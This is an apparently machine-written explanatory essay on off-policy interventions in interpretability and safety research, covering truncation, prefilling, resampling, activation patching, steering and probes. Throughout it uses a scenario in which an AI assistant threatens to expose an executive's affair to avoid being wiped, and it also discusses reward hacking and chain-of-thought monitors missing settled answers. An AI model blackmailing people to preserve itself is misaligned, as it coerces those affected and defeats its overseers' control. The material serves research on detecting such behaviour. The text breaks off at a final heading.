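# Off-policy interventions as evidence about what a language model internally represents

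## How a language model produces text, and where experimenters step in

In an off-policy intervention, a researcher puts a language model into a state it would not have reached by itself, then studies its response. The researcher may cut the model's reasoning short, insert a sentence as if the model had written it, demand an answer early, or overwrite some of the numbers inside the network while it runs. Researchers rely on such experiments in interpretability, the study of what a network computes, and in safety evaluation, the study of whether a model would do harm. In both fields, they use the model's response in this unusual state to draw conclusions about the model under normal conditions.

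### From one token to the next

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A sampling program draws one of them according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

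P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model's *policy* is its probability distribution over what it writes next, given everything before. The model samples from this distribution at random, so one prompt can lead to many different texts. A *rollout* is one complete continuation, and the *prefix* is the text up to the point where an experimenter intervenes. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. That reasoning becomes part of the context and, like any other text, shifts the probabilities for everything after it.

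The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this process as repeated addition. At every layer, an attention block adds information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block adds the result of processing that position alone. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a researcher can read or overwrite about 131,000 numbers per token.

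Attention in these models is *causal*, meaning that the activations at a position depend only on that position and earlier ones. If a researcher deletes everything after the tenth sentence of a chain of thought, the activations over the first ten sentences don't change. If the researcher inserts a foreign sentence there instead, the first ten are still unaffected, but the activations differ from the inserted sentence onward. Moving a passage of reasoning under a different prompt changes the activations throughout the passage, because the same words now follow different text.

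### On-policy and off-policy

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models on a scenario adapted from work Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic the same year. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads and sends email at a consulting firm. Alex learns from the inbox that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm, that only the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, can stop the wipe, and that Kyle is hiding an affair. The session starts at 4:53 pm. Alex reasons in a private scratchpad and then sends its emails, which may contain a graceful farewell, a business argument against the wipe, or a threat to expose Kyle.

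Suppose a researcher wants to know what would happen if Alex hesitated halfway through. The researcher could type "But wait, is this really the right approach?" into the scratchpad, or rerun the model from that point until it expresses doubt in its own words. Macar and colleagues call a change *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning before it, and *off-policy* if the model would not plausibly have produced it, for example because a person wrote the text or because it comes from another context.

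Whether text is on-policy therefore depends on more than who wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked a model to describe haggis and kept the first words of its answer, "Haggis is". Those words are on-policy after that request, but G. and Lindsey treat them as off-policy after an open request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, because that request left the choice of food to the model.

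The model's own probabilities can measure how plausible a token is. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) defines the *surprisal* of a token as the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens score high. The *entropy* of the model's prediction is the average surprisal when the model samples from its own distribution. G. and Lindsey therefore use entropy H as the baseline for surprisal S and measure the relative excess, (S − H)/H. Suppose the model gives "email" a probability of one half, and "warn" and "tell" almost one quarter each. The entropy is then about 1.5 bits. "Warn" has a surprisal of about 2 bits, an excess of one third, which is ordinary. A word with one chance in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits, an excess of more than five.

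One surprising token proves little, because random sampling sometimes produces them. A passage that stays well above the expected level of surprise is stronger evidence, and researchers can check any passage this way. *onPanda* (2026), a tool for correcting model responses by hand, recomputes the probability of every token in a pasted text with a single request, if the model's interface supports it.

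Macar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens and makes text less surprising on average than the entropy would suggest. The fair comparison is therefore with rollouts sampled at the same settings. The researchers also sorted their inserted sentences by origin rather than by measured probability. "But I'm not sure." appears both among the sentences from other models and among those from the same model's other rollouts, and Alex would plausibly have written it anyway in some contexts.

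A language model assigns probabilities to tokens but not to its own activations, so researchers can't use those probabilities to assess altered activations. Instead, they look at *divergence*, the distance between the altered activations and those the model produces naturally. The reference point is the model's *ordinary state*, which is the activations it has when it runs unaltered on a context that arises in normal use.

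### Why use unnatural inputs at all

The simplest reason for experimenters to step in is that the behaviours they want to study are rare. If a model resorted to blackmail in one rollout out of ten thousand, a researcher who wanted fifty cases would need about half a million rollouts. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) say that writing text in the model's name is attractive because it lets researchers put the model into a rare state without waiting for one to occur. Transcripts of serious misconduct written by the tested model itself were so hard to obtain that one of their experiments had none to use as a control.

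Even when the behaviour is common enough to observe, observation alone doesn't show what causes it. Rollouts that end in a threat will probably differ from the peaceful ones in several ways at once. They may include more discussion of the affair, more mentions of the deadline, or more text overall. All of these differences would correlate with blackmail, but some may not contribute to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to remove or change one piece of information and check whether the later computation changes as expected. But changing one thing alone often creates a combination that never occurs in normal use. The response is then informative only if certain conditions hold, and the experimenter has to show that they do.

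### The tools

Most of the tools change the text. *Truncation* cuts off the chain of thought at a chosen point, for instance just after Alex notes that only Kyle can stop the wipe. The remaining text is the model's own reasoning, and its activations are unchanged.

In a *forced answer*, the experimenter adds a cue after the cut, such as "My decision on whether to threaten Kyle is", to make the model answer at once. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this with multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Theater* and measure the probabilities of the four answer letters. They note that the cue is itself off-policy.

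In *prefilling*, experimenters insert text the model did not write, such as the first line of a threatening email to Kyle, into the model's own turn and let the model continue. Wang and colleagues insert such text inside the reasoning, at the start of the answer, or in an earlier turn of the conversation.

In *resampling*, the researcher keeps the prefix and has the model regenerate the rest many times, then counts how many of these rollouts end in blackmail. Macar and colleagues used 100 rollouts per sentence, and the model wrote every word after the prefix.

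Experimenters can also intervene inside the network. *Activation patching* replaces some activations in one run with values from another run, such as one in which the inbox doesn't mention the affair. If Alex then threatens Kyle less often, the replaced activations had some effect on the threat.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) builds its direction d by contrasting activations from benign behaviour with activations from reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). It then changes each activation a to a − αd, where α sets the strength. For Alex, the contrast would be between rollouts with threats and rollouts with farewells.

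A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the email the model is about to write will contain a threat. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard method, which leaves the model unchanged.

### Four claims behind "the model represents X"

Researchers often conclude from such experiments that a model "represents" something. The word covers claims of very different strength. Let X be the fact that Kyle has a secret he wants to keep. Someone who says that the model represents X may mean any of these:

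- A researcher can read X from the model's activations.
- The model uses X in its ordinary behaviour.
- The model would act on X in situations it has not yet met.
- The model is able to compute X.

A successful probe supports the claim that X is readable, and even that claim needs checking. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves of the board game Othello. Probes can recover the board position from its activations, but a powerful enough probe might instead recover the list of moves and compute the position itself, whether or not the network had done so. A probe might also succeed by picking up word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns four published analyses, replacing the language model's activations with static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. If a probe for Kyle's secret did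 equally well on such vectors, it might be detecting little more than the name of his lover.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either. Boppana and colleagues found that simple linear probes predicted a model's final answer from its reasoning no better than chance, while probes that pool activations from many positions succeeded.

Saying that a model uses information is a stronger claim than saying that its activations carry it, and philosophers tend to include use in the definition of "representation". *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports three criteria from Harding: the activations carry information about X, the system uses that information for its task, and the system can misrepresent X. The paper itself does not require the third. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) shows how misrepresentation can be useful in explaining a network that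 computes whether things are the same. When the network misrepresents two different inputs as equal, that error helps explain its wrong output.

Probes can read information well where a network doesn't use it, and poorly where it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision networks that count objects. At the objects' positions in the last layer, probes read the count very well, but patching no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions even though probes recovered little. G. and Lindsey similarly found that they could easily decode the entropy of a language model's next prediction, but steering along that representation hardly changed the entropy. Steering along the representation of how surprising the last token had been did change it.

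A failed edit does not prove that the model ignores the information the edit targeted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent, gpt-oss-20b, moving through a small grid world with a key and a locked door. The researchers could predict fairly well how decided the model was from the last dozen reasoning tokens before a forced answer (a rank correlation of 0.77). Steering at that site produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole stretch of activations with those from another decision redirected 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Transplanting reasoning text had a much larger effect. The model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning an average probability of about 0.6 or more, against roughly 0.15 for its original move. Okcu and colleagues warn that the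 weak edits do not show that the model leaves the information unused. The comparison is also imperfect because the readout measured how decided the model was, while the edits tried to change which move it made.

Hu and colleagues point out that a successful edit establishes that a component matters, but not what it does. Later parts of the network can partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one, so the measured effect combines the component's contribution with the network's response to its loss.

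Safety evaluators usually need to know what a model represents in situations they haven't tested, and one scenario can give only weak evidence about that. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes *uniformity* as a criterion, meaning that a representation works the same way across domains, which would let researchers read a model's beliefs in new ones. The paper predicts that real models will satisfy this criterion only in part. A direction that represents "this person has a secret" in Alex's inbox would have to work the same way in a hospital or a bank, with no deadline and no threat of a wipe. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments stay close to specific prompts.

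Claims about what a model can do need less evidence than claims about what it usually does, so an unnatural input is not a flaw in itself. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes capabilities that are latent in a model, which prompting or steering can bring out, from capabilities that are absent and require training. If Alex drafts a competent threat under steering, the model is able to draft one, regardless of how it behaves the rest of the time. But the researcher has to make sure that the intervention did not supply the ability being tested. If the researcher writes an email opening that already mentions the affair and states what is demanded in return for silence, the researcher has done the planning, and a model that finishes the email has shown only that it can continue from there.

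## What makes a response to an unnatural input informative

Researchers use all of these tools to infer how a model computes without intervention from how it responds in an unnatural state. The response is a fact about the network, but it is evidence about the ordinary computation only if that computation also produced the response. How safe it is to assume this depends on what the tool disturbed.

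### What each tool disturbs

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain of equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of successive layers, and Y is the output. The network is deterministic, so the same input and intervention always give the same activations. In a language model, the only random step is the sampling program's draw of a token. An experimenter can change the input without changing the equations, or override one of the equations.

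Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning disturbs very little. Attention is causal, so the cue that prompts the answer cannot change the activations over the reasoning before it. Only the readout is unnatural, because the experimenter demands a decision when the model would have kept reasoning, and does so in words the model would not have chosen. But the model also computes while it processes the cue, so the answer may contain something that was not in the earlier activations.

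Prefilling changes the input but not how the network processes it, so every activation is still the one the network computes for that text. However, the text now includes words the model did not write. If the researcher writes the first line of a threatening email, the model continues from a context in which Alex has already begun to blackmail Kyle, and it may respond to the oddity of that context as well as to the threat.

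Patching and steering change H₂ directly, so it no longer comes from f₂(H₁) alone, and f₃ has to process a vector that may not correspond to any text. But they also let the researcher change one direction in one layer without changing the input text.

Resampling doesn't interfere with the model, so all the activations are ordinary. But it can only produce behavior that the model sometimes shows. If Alex never hesitates at a certain point, resampling can't show what hesitating there would have led to.

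### When the model's own samples are enough

The term "off-policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers often want to know how well one policy would perform but only have records from another. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) call the policy that produced the records the behaviour policy and the policy being studied the evaluation policy. For Alex, the behaviour policy is the model's own, and the evaluation policy is that of an imaginary model that always writes a certain sentence s after the prefix x.

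A standard estimator weights each recorded outcome by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Let p be the probability that the real model writes s after x, and let Y be 1 if a rollout ends in blackmail and 0 otherwise. A rollout that continues with s gets the weight 1/p, and any other rollout gets 0. Over n rollouts, the estimated blackmail rate after s is

(1/n) × Σ Yᵢ / p, summed over the rollouts that continue with s.

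About n × p rollouts continue with s, so the estimate is roughly the share of those rollouts that end in blackmail. It has a causal meaning because, once the prefix is fixed, only the random draw decides whether s comes next, so no hidden factor can make both s and blackmail more likely.

That protection disappears if the researcher collects sentences of doubt from anywhere in the rollouts, because the text between the prefix and the doubt may have influenced both the doubt and the outcome. Adjusting for all of the text doesn't solve the problem. As *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) explains, a complete text determines whether it has the property under study, so no text without the property can match one that has it. The paper instead compresses each text into a representation that keeps what the adjustment needs and discards enough of the rest that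 texts with and without the property can be compared.

The estimator also fails if p is zero, because the weight is then infinite and there are no rollouts to apply it to. Statisticians call the requirement that s have positive probability given x *overlap* or *positivity*, and *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) connects it with what reinforcement learning calls coverage. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires a number W such that the evaluation policy never makes an action more than W times as likely as the behaviour policy does. If the behaviour policy never takes an action, we can't identify what would follow it, however many times we run that policy.

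These ratios multiply from step to step. If a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of one half, no single token is surprising, but the model writes that exact sentence only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Researchers therefore group sentences by meaning. This makes expressions of doubt common enough to study, but it averages over sentences that may have different effects. For example, "Is this even legal?" and "Kyle might call my bluff" both express doubt, but the second could well lead to a firmer threat.

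Estimating the effect of a rare sentence from unedited rollouts can take many samples. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 rollouts from the point where Alex notes that only Kyle can stop the wipe. The next sentence expresses doubt in 50 of them (5%), and 10% of those end in blackmail. The standard error of that rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 4 percentage points. If 30% of the other 950 rollouts end in blackmail, the difference is 20 points with a standard error of about 4.5, which is large enough to be clear. Reducing the standard error of the 10% rate to one point would take 900 rollouts that express doubt, or about 18,000 rollouts in total.

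Now suppose the probability of doubt is 0.1%. A thousand rollouts will contain about one case, and more than a third of the time they will contain none, so a thousand is too few to estimate the rate. Matching the original 50 cases would take about 50,000 rollouts.

Macar and colleagues used less compute by sampling a batch of candidates for only the next sentence and keeping those with the meaning they wanted. A researcher can then run many rollouts from each of these sentences. But 100 rollouts from a single sentence measure the effect of that sentence, and provide little evidence about the effect of doubt in general.

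*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes treatments that happen to be missing from the data from treatments that cannot occur, such as a hysterectomy in a biological male. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model can in principle produce any sentence, but sampling settings can rule some tokens out. Macar and colleagues used a top-p value of 0.95, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability and gives every other token a probability of exactly zero.

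### Outside the natural range

Statisticians often respond to poor overlap by trimming or reweighting the unsupported cases. *DOLCE* (2025) argues that this typically changes the population under study, which defeats the purpose when the unsupported cases are the ones that matter. A safety evaluator faces this problem when studying what follows a very rare lapse.

Khan and colleagues report a range instead of a single number. They assume that similar cases have similar outcomes, with the expected outcome changing by at most L times the distance between two cases. Suppose Alex blackmails Kyle in 10% of rollouts after expressing doubt at a prefix where doubt sometimes occurs. With L = 1, the blackmail rate after expressing doubt at a prefix 0.2 away is between 0 and 30%. At a distance of 0.9, the range is 0 to 100%. These ranges depend heavily on how distance is measured, which Khan and colleagues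 leave to domain knowledge. Choosing a measure for text is hard because a single "not" barely changes the wording but can reverse what follows.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) derives a related limit for audits that score a fixed set of responses instead of the model's own. The measured risk differs from the risk in deployment by at most 2 × L_max × TV. L_max is the largest possible loss, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the fixed responses' distribution and the model's own give to any event. If losses run from 0 to L_max, the bound rules nothing out once TV reaches one half. For handwritten text that the model almost never produces, TV is close to one.

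Off-policy interventions avoid part of this problem. The researcher can insert a sentence the model never writes and measure the blackmail rate directly instead of extrapolating it. The researcher still has to assume that the model would respond in the same way, by the same mechanism, if it had come to doubt the plan by itself. This assumption is *invariance*. *Augmented Weighted Estimators Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation* describes its counterpart in statistics, the assumption that one model of the outcome holds both where there is overlap and where there is none. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), the philosopher James Woodward gives a general definition, in which a relationship is invariant if it continues to hold under some class of interventions.

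Inserting a sentence or patching a layer leaves a language model's weights unchanged, so in one sense the model is always invariant. But a large network can reach the same output in more than one way, and the researcher's claim is usually about one particular way.

### Changing one thing and nothing else

Woodward's work belongs to interventionism, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies to neural networks. On this view, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. In the usual example, a fall in air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm. The needle therefore predicts the storm, but pushing it by hand doesn't affect the weather. A direction in a model's activations can be like the needle. A probe may use it to predict a threat even though the email depends on something else. Steering changes the activations along that direction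 directly, like pushing the needle by hand.

That definition depends largely on what "in the right way" means. Woodward requires that the intervention alone account for the change in X, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with the other causes of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the second requirement with a placebo effect. Patients who receive a drug recover because being treated encourages them, although the drug itself does nothing. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even though the experimenter decided who would take it.

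Inserting a sentence can change a model's behavior regardless of what the sentence says. When a researcher adds "But wait, is this really the right approach?" to Alex's scratchpad to introduce doubt, the sentence also makes the reasoning longer, interrupts a plan, and perhaps changes the style, and the model might register it as foreign. Any of these could lower the blackmail rate. A patch or a steering vector can also have unintended effects, such as activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that such experiments assume the internal states they produce are realistic, often without testing this. They add that whether a departure from realistic states matters depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

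Woodward denies that his conditions are viciously circular. A researcher testing whether doubt reduces blackmail needs to know what other effects the inserted sentence has, but doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, the result holds for the tested conditions but may not carry over to new attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a successful intervention can also bypass the model's natural computation.

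But Joshi and colleagues also give an argument for unusual interventions. A magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a researcher who used only ordinary inputs might miss real structure in a model.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists who stimulate or silence neurons have argued about this question for years. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, describe the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. During a task, the point stays within a small part of the space, which they call the intrinsic manifold. A perturbation may move it elsewhere on the manifold or push it off. They imagine a Martian who wants to understand a clock and can move every atom in it. The Martian would learn little by moving atoms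 at random and far more by turning a whole cogwheel.

Even a change that stays on the manifold is natural only for the neurons the experimenter controls, because it breaks their usual correlations with the rest of the brain. Activation patching has the same problem. Activations from a run in which the inbox never mentions the affair are natural in themselves, but the patch combines them with activations that still represent the affair. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) similarly argues that splicing together features of different inputs, as some explanation methods do, generally breaks constraints that real data satisfy.

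Jazayeri and Afraz think off-manifold experiments can be informative. Electrical stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar flashes, which suggests that the activity is unlike anything normal vision produces. Strong stimulation still triggers a reflexive turn towards a target. They conclude that this response doesn't need every dimension of the natural activity, which a natural perturbation could not have shown. The conclusion assumes that the signal took its usual route, but they acknowledge that off-manifold perturbations can engage extraneous pathways.

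They are much more sceptical of null results. In one experiment they discuss, silencing the premotor cortex on one side of a mouse's brain did not change the selectivity of the activity that prepares a movement. Silencing both sides disrupted it strongly, even when the experimenters accounted for the volume of tissue, so one hemisphere had apparently compensated for the other. Similarly, if a handwritten sentence of doubt leaves Alex's blackmail rate unchanged, doubt may be irrelevant to the decision. But the model may also have ignored the sentence because it did not fit, or the later reasoning may have restored the plan.

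A response is also much better evidence when behavior shifts in a predicted direction than when performance only gets worse. In rats that had to tell sounds apart, broad disturbance of the auditory cortex made performance worse. Stimulating only its projections to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, pushed the animals' choices in the direction that the tuning of those neurons predicted. The same distinction matters for language models, because an intervention that garbles Alex's emails will also reduce the blackmail rate to zero.

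### The objection from feature removal

Explanation methods for text classifiers often delete words from an input and measure how much the model's confidence falls. Hooker and colleagues, among other critics, objected that the shortened inputs are unlike the training data, so nobody can tell whether confidence falls because information is missing or because the input is unusual.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. The question of what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar concerns a different model. Their own objection is that readers take the explanation to describe what the model learned, when the response may reflect something else. If a classifier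 learns the sentiment of single words, and each word is then replaced with a mask token that never occurred in training, the prediction for the mask can't come from anything the model learned about sentiment. It depends largely on the model's initial settings and the random seed.

Their remedy is to train on the strange inputs by adding to each batch a copy of every example with most of its words removed. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on the reduced inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. The explanations also changed. On a set of yes/no questions, removing the words that a random search had marked as important lowered confidence by 56 points in the standard models but by only 32 in the retrained ones. Part of the standard models' drop apparently came from the unfamiliarity of the inputs.

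Someone who wants to understand an existing language model can't use this remedy, because retraining produces a different model. The objection also applies more to some tools than to others. Language models learn from vast amounts of text by other writers, so a sentence that a person writes into Alex's scratchpad can be off-policy without being unlike the training data. Heavily altered activations are more like the mask token, because the later layers may never have processed anything similar.

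### Checks that make invariance credible

No single experiment can prove invariance, but several checks can show that it fails. The simplest is a neutral control, in which the researcher replaces the doubt with a sentence of the same length and surprisal that has no bearing on the decision, such as a remark about the office's opening hours. If both sentences lower the blackmail rate by 15 points, the doubt had no effect beyond that of inserting an irrelevant sentence. For steering, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same size.

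Controls can also test whether the measurement is reliable. Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning between decisions of their grid-world agent and compared 396 mismatched pairs with 396 congruent ones, in which the prompt and reasoning favoured the same move. With the latest cut, the forced answer agreed with the reasoning in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs and 98.5% of the congruent ones. The result for the congruent pairs shows that the forced answer was evidently a reliable way to read off the move when the prompt and reasoning didn't conflict.

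*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a neighbouring token position as its control. Steering, patching and added noise shifted Gemma 3's activations by similar amounts at the position of interest and at the one after it, but the effects on the model's stated confidence differed markedly between the two positions. General disruption would not explain that difference.

The same study reports that the altered activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. This offers limited reassurance, because activations from different trials already had a similarity of at least 0.997 in about 95% of pairs, so the measure is barely affected by what distinguishes one trial from another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that two common measures of distance did little better than chance, and often worse, at identifying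 interventions that gave the right answer through a hidden pathway.

Varying the strength of an intervention gives further evidence. A researcher can measure steering strength in units of the natural spread along the chosen direction, and grade inserted sentences from mild unease to outright refusal. An effect that appears within the natural range and grows steadily is easier to trust than one that appears only at five times the natural spread. But a sudden jump doesn't prove that the effect is an artefact, since a real decision may have a threshold.

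Agreement between interventions is more informative when they disturb different things. Suppose three methods are used to test whether doubt makes a model less likely to choose blackmail. Inserting a handwritten sentence of doubt adds text the model didn't write but leaves the network intact. Patching in activations from a rollout that contains doubt overwrites the model's internal state without changing the text. Resampling does neither, but it works only where doubt occurs naturally. If all three lower the blackmail rate by similar amounts, an artefact would have to arise separately in the first two methods and happen to match the effect of the third. Inserting a handwritten sentence and then forcing an answer gives less assurance, because both steps add text the model didn't write.

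The most direct way to test a handwritten insertion is to compare its effect with that of naturally occurring cases. In the example above, 10% of the rollouts with a natural doubt ended in blackmail, compared with 30% of the others. The researcher can insert a handwritten doubt at the same prefix and measure the rate again. If it is about 12%, the handwritten sentence is a fair substitute there, which gives some reason to trust it at similar prefixes where natural doubts are too rare to study. If it is 28%, the sentence is a poor substitute, and a null result at those other prefixes would be very weak evidence that natural doubts have no effect there.

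Finally, the researcher can vary parts of the context that bear on the claim. Woodward gives the example of the statement that all the coins in his pocket are dimes. It stays true in any weather, but the weather has nothing to do with the coins. The way to test it is to put in a different kind of coin. Changing Kyle's surname or the firm's name is as irrelevant as changing the weather. A more demanding test would give someone else the power to stop the wipe, remove the deadline, or replace the affair with a secret that nobody would mind sharing.

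## Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer

Researchers rarely force just one answer from a chain of thought. They split the finished chain into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs, and force an answer after each one. For a question q with reasoning steps r₁, …, rₙ and a cue c, the probability of answer a after step t is

pₜ(a) = P(a | q, r₁, …, rₜ, c)

Comparing these probabilities at every t shows how the answer develops along the chain. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls the resulting answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ an *answer trajectory*, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. For example, a four-step chain might give the trajectory C, C, B, B, B. Researchers usually take this to mean that the model settled on B by the end of the second step and that the last two steps made no difference. Most of the dispute about forced answers is about this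 interpretation.

### The early-answering test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used truncation to look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is certain. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and cut each chain after every sentence in turn. To get an answer from each shortened chain, they added a user turn asking for the single most likely answer, then supplied the opening words of the reply.

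They recorded how often the truncated chain led to the same answer as the full one, plotted this match rate against the share of the chain kept, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the answer always matches, and 0.3 if the match rate climbs steadily from 40% with no reasoning to 100% with the full chain. The area was 0.44 for algebra problems from the AQuA benchmark, where reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the problems, and 0.02 for the easier set of school science questions from ARC.

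The low score on the science questions is weak evidence about the reasoning, because the model got 96% of them right with or without it. Two sets of answers that are each wrong 4% of the time can differ on at most 8% of questions. To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions a model answers the same way with and without reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) criticises this measure. A capable model can look unfaithful on it simply because it is right both times.

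Accuracy gains don't fully explain the area, though. On the logic benchmark LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the area was 0.26, the second highest of the eight benchmarks. The reasoning evidently changed many answers while barely improving overall accuracy.

Counting matches misses any change in confidence that leaves the top answer in place. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, therefore use log-probabilities. If a is the answer the model gave after its full reasoning, the effect of removing step i and everything after it is

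log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

For Qwen3-8B, the average drop was 3.47 on grade-school arithmetic, which makes the original answer about 32 times less likely. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the drop was 0.15, which makes it about 1.2 times less likely. Swaroop and colleagues value this measure because it needs no edited or invented steps, so a model's sensitivity to such edits can't affect the result.

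Log-probabilities have their own weakness when a model is always confident. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a model that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. The model gave its decision a probability near one whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so measures based on log-probabilities showed no contribution from any step.

### Three ways to predict the final answer

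Boppana and colleagues used forced answers to look for *performative* reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

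They tried to predict the model's eventual answer from each partial chain, whether or not that answer was correct. To force an answer, they closed R1's reasoning and wrote the start of a structured reply, stopping just before the answer letter. They chose this wording because it most often made R1 answer immediately with one of the four letters.

Their second method was an *attention probe*, which takes the activations for all the text so far as input and learns which positions to weight most heavily. The best one predicted R1's final answers to MMLU questions with 88% accuracy, averaged over positions in the chain. An attention probe trained on randomly shuffled labels reached only 28%, so the best probe was not simply learning to solve the task by itself.

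The third method used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. It received only the text, with instructions not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the reasoning clearly leaned towards an option.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To measure the gap, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy along the chain and averaged the difference between the slopes:

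| Model and questions | Probe vs monitor | Forced answer vs monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often performative on easy questions and largely genuine on hard ones. The contrast is very clear for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS.

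Because the measure compares slopes, it doesn't show how far ahead one method is. If a probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the gap would be zero. R1's tiny gap on GPQA therefore means that the text and the activations became more informative at about the same rate, but the text could still have lagged behind. The monitor's instructions also affect the result. When a model goes through four options in turn, a monitor told to prefer "N/A" reports no answer until the end, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

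Boppana and colleagues also looked at where the reasoning appeared to change course. They called a chain highly confident if the probe gave its top answer a probability of at least 90% from the start and never dropped below that. R1 produced 215 such chains out of 522 on MMLU. In these chains, 1.5% of steps reconsidered an earlier point and 0.1% backtracked, compared with 3.3% and 0.3% in the rest. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 5.3% of steps changing course in some way in confident chains and 9.6% in the others.

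They take this as evidence that such moments reflect real uncertainty. But harder questions probably cause both lower confidence and more second thoughts, so the pattern doesn't show that any particular "wait" marks a change in the model's answer. Boppana and colleagues found mixed evidence for such a link within individual chains. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's confidence as elsewhere. They found no such relationship on GPQA, and GPT-OSS seemed to reconsider before the shift.

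### Why forced answers fell behind in smaller models

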